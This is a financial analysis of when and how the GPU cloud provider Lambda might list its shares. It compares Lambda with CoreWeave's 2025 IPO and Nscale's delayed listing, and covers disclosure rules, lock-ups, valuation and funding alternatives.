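Companies often announce that they have filed a confidential draft, as OpenAI did in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). They don't have to, so Lambda's silence is only weak evidence that it has not filed. Anthropic also first filed in June and published its prospectus on October 26, more than four months later. At that pace, a draft filed in January 2027 would become public in May or June, and trading could begin a few weeks later. Lambda could file its first draft as late as summer 2027 and still list before the end of the year.

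Lambda may have less to prepare if it files a draft by the end of 2026. A company with less than $1.235 billion of revenue in its latest full year can provide two years of audited accounts instead of three, and can disclose less about executives' pay. Lambda's 2025 revenue of about $700 million is below that limit, but its 2026 forecast is above it. A company that files a draft while it qualifies can keep using the lighter rules for up to a year after it stops qualifying. Lambda may not qualify even now, though, because issuing more than $1 billion of ordinary debt securities within three years also ends the exemption, and it is unclear whether any of its loans count.

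Lambda also needs up-to-date accounts. It can use its September 2026 figures for an IPO until about mid-February 2027. After that, it must show investors audited results for all of 2026, and these audits usually take until March. Lambda's realistic listing dates therefore start in the spring.

The lock-up is a contract with the banks that temporarily bars existing shareholders from selling. It matters because an IPO usually sells only a small part of a company. If Lambda sold $3 billion of new shares at $79, roughly the price in the October round, those 38 million shares would be 14% of the total. Holders of the other 86% would be unable to sell for six months, and could then all sell within days. CoreWeave's shares fell by about a third in two days in August 2025 as its lock-up ended, although a larger loss than analysts had expected also contributed. Blackstone and Coatue would normally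 be locked up too. If Lambda listed in June, they could not sell before December, so the first day's price would be a poor guide to their eventual return.

### What the prospectus would reveal

Almost everything uncertain about Lambda's finances is something a prospectus has to cover, though with gaps.

| Open question | What Lambda would disclose | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contract | Its length, main conditions and rights to cancel | The price per GPU-hour |
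| Dependence on customers | The revenue share of each customer above 10% | Some customers' names |
| How long the chips last | The depreciation period | What Lambda really expects old chips to earn |
| Dealings with insiders | Transactions with directors and holders of more than 5% | Transactions with smaller holders |
| The $4 billion round | The type of share and any special rights | Side agreements that are not material |
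| Debt and cash | The amount drawn, the repayment dates and the main restrictions | – |

Companies can redact contract terms that they keep confidential and that investors do not need, so hourly prices rarely appear. If Nvidia owns less than 5% of Lambda and has no board seat, Lambda might not have to list their dealings in the section on insiders. Nvidia would still appear as a large customer and the only supplier of GPUs, but readers would have to piece the relationship together from several sections.

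Nscale's filing shows how much information an IPO filing can make public. The company's largest customer provided 52% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 73% in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026). Nscale also disclosed $5.5 billion in debt, $3.6 billion in cash and a further sale of up to $1 billion in notes or shares to Nvidia.

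Anthropic can end its $44.6 billion contract with Nscale if Nscale fails to raise the money or to open the site on time, according to 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026). Lambda's contract was reported within a week of Nscale's, also runs for six years, and also depends on an unfinished site, so it very probably has a similar clause. If so, Lambda must raise money to keep part of the $50 billion backlog that its fundraising depends on.

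### CoreWeave listed at a lower price

CoreWeave planned to sell 49 million shares in March 2025 at $47 to $55 each. Investors worried about its debt and its dependence on Microsoft, and it sold 37.5 million at $40. It raised $1.5 billion, compared with the about $2.5 billion it would have raised from the original plan at the middle of the price range. Nvidia reportedly helped by ordering $250 million of the shares. They closed their first day of trading at the $40 offering price.

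| Date | CoreWeave share price | Change since the IPO |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, IPO | $40 | – |
| June 2025, peak | $187 | +368% |
| April 2026, paid by Jane Street | $109 | +173% |
| December 4, 2026 | About $48 | +20% |

The share price more than quadrupled within three months of a poor IPO but did not hold that level. An investor who bought at the IPO and kept the shares had earned about 11% a year by December 2026.

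CoreWeave's shares were still up about 20% for the year in late August 2026, according to 中财网's *AI云新贵Lambda洽谈30亿融资 估值将达120亿备战IPO* (2026). They fell more than 40% in the month to November 10. Wheatley mentions the fear of rising interest rates, which hurt indebted companies most, and the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, which was unsettling the wider market.

The recovery began with CoreWeave's results that evening. Revenue was $3.66 billion, about $110 million more than analysts expected, and CoreWeave raised its forecast for annual adjusted operating income from at most $1.15 billion to at least $1.275 billion. It also said that most of its funding for 2027 would come from customers' prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia, and that new debt would be tied to particular contracts. It would not sell more unsecured parent-company bonds at current yields.

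CoreWeave's shares rose sharply the next day, but by early December they were down to about $48. The Foreign Policy Journal reported that yields on the company's bonds rose even as the shares jumped, a sign that lenders were less impressed from the start. Good results stopped the shares' fall for a few days in November, but the worry about debt remained.

CoreWeave's March 2025 share sale is the better guide to Lambda's price. CoreWeave sold its shares for 22% less than the middle of its price range. If Lambda aimed for $79 a share and took the same cut, it would list at about $62. All its shares after a $4 billion round would then be worth $14.5 billion instead of $18.5 billion, and the new investors' $4 billion stake would be worth $3.1 billion. They might accept that if they expected the price to rise later. If they had negotiated a ratchet, the other shareholders would bear part of the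 loss.

Lambda will have to start preparing its listing without knowing what the market will be like when it finishes, because conditions can change quickly. In June 2026 the data center developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of bonds at 7% to build a site for CoreWeave, compared with 10% the previous November, according to *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026). Five months later some of CoreWeave's own bonds yielded more than 16%. The bonds differ in security, so their yields are not directly comparable, but lenders went from eager to nervous in less time than an IPO takes to prepare.

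### Nscale filed and then waited

Nscale is closer to Lambda in several ways. Investors valued it at $14.6 billion in March 2026, almost exactly Lambda's reported pre-money price. Its largest customer is also Anthropic, which it is due to serve from a single unfinished site. Nscale filed publicly on September 18 to list in New York, naming 23 underwriters but no price, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NSCALE files S-1 for NYSE listing, backed by 23 underwriters* (2026). It reportedly hoped to raise up to $3 billion.

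In October Microsoft reportedly withdrew as the main customer for Nscale's planned site in Essex, England, which also faced delays in getting power (Dina, 2026, *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*). On November 10 Reuters relayed a Telegraph report that managers might postpone the $35 billion listing (Coglianese, 2026, *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports*). Two days later Nscale amended its prospectus and again left the price blank. It estimated a net loss of $1.69 billion on revenue of $307.5 million for the first nine months of 2026.

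By early December, Nscale's listing had moved to 2027, most likely to March. 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) attributes the delay to weaker confidence in AI infrastructure and obstacles to Nscale's building projects in Britain and Norway. Managers and investors also disagreed over price, with managers wanting more than $30 billion and investors suggesting $16 billion to $19 billion.

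The investors' range was still 10% to 30% above the March valuation. But if it included $3 billion of new money from the IPO, they were valuing the existing business at $13 billion to $16 billion, roughly what it had been worth before the Anthropic contract. That would mean they assigned little or no value to Nscale's $44.6 billion of new orders. A likely reason is Nscale's unbuilt data centers, which The Information cites in the title of its article, *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch*.

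This is bad news for Lambda's valuation, which rose in a similar way after a similar contract. Nscale reported $103.4 billion of active and contracted business, so investors were offering 15 to 18 cents per dollar of it. At the same rate, Lambda's backlog would support a valuation of only $7.7 billion to $9.2 billion. Lambda deserves a better rate because it expects about $1.5 billion of revenue this year and has run GPU clouds since 2018, whereas Nscale's sales were tiny until recently. Lambda also has less to build, because Hut 8 is putting up the Texas site. Nscale's "contracted business" may also include items that Lambda leaves out of its backlog. Even so, investors who discount Nscale's unbuilt sites are unlikely to pay full price for Lambda's.

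Nscale estimates that it needs at least $30 billion to build the 460-megawatt data center for Anthropic, or about $65 million per megawatt. At that rate, Lambda's 350 megawatts in Texas would cost about $23 billion. That figure includes buildings and an on-site power supply, which Lambda does not have to pay for upfront, so its own bill is probably lower unless newer chips cost much more.

If Nscale listed in March and sold its shares at a good price, Lambda's banks could cite the sale to investors a few months later. A failed sale would give investors a recent reason to refuse Lambda as well. A successful sale could also use up some of the money that funds are willing to put into neoclouds that depend on Anthropic, though $3 billion is small for the American market.

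The construction schedule may matter more. Beacon Point's first hall is not due until the third quarter of 2027. If Lambda listed before then, investors would be paying for an empty site, which they resisted doing with Nscale. By late 2027 Lambda might be able to show them machines that earn revenue. But if Anthropic's capacity is in the second phase, waiting until the end of 2027 would not help, because that phase opens in 2028.

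### If the market is closed

When demand was weak, CoreWeave sold fewer shares at a lower price, and Lambda could do the same. Stephen Balaban argued for listing because it gives access to a much larger pool of capital, and a listed company can sell more shares later if its price recovers. But a lower price would dilute existing owners more. Raising $2 billion at $79 a share would give the buyers about 10% of Lambda, while raising it at a price 30% lower would give them more than 13%.

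Lambda could also stay private and wait, which would be a much better option if it raises the full $4 billion. It could then equip much or all of the Texas site without an IPO, depending on how much its lenders contribute. If the round closes at half the size or falls through, Lambda, like Nscale, would have to raise money to keep its contract. The round therefore matters more to Lambda's customers and lenders than the listing date does.

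Waiting has been difficult for Nscale. In November it revised an earlier statement that it had enough money for at least 12 months, saying it would need more in 2027. It also stopped most hiring for several months, after growing from about 300 employees to 1,100 in a year, according to 金融界's *Nscale筹备350亿美元IPO 放缓招聘 主要针对后台职能岗位* (2026). The freeze did not affect the people building data centers. Lambda could save money the same way, but salaries are a small part of a neocloud's costs, so the savings would not pay for a site full of GPUs.

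Customer prepayments, which CoreWeave is relying on for 2027, would bring in far more. But Anthropic has large bills of its own, and it would know that Lambda had few alternatives when Lambda asked for an advance. Loans backed by Microsoft's or Nvidia's contracts would cost more but would probably stay available, because they depend more on those customers' credit than on Lambda's share price.

Lambda's remaining choice is to build less. It could turn down new contracts, serve its existing ones and use the rent to repay its loans. That would protect existing shareholders from selling shares at a low price, but the investors valuing Lambda at $14.5 billion are paying mostly for growth. A smaller Lambda might stay financially sound while the market is closed to new listings and still be worth much less than they paid.
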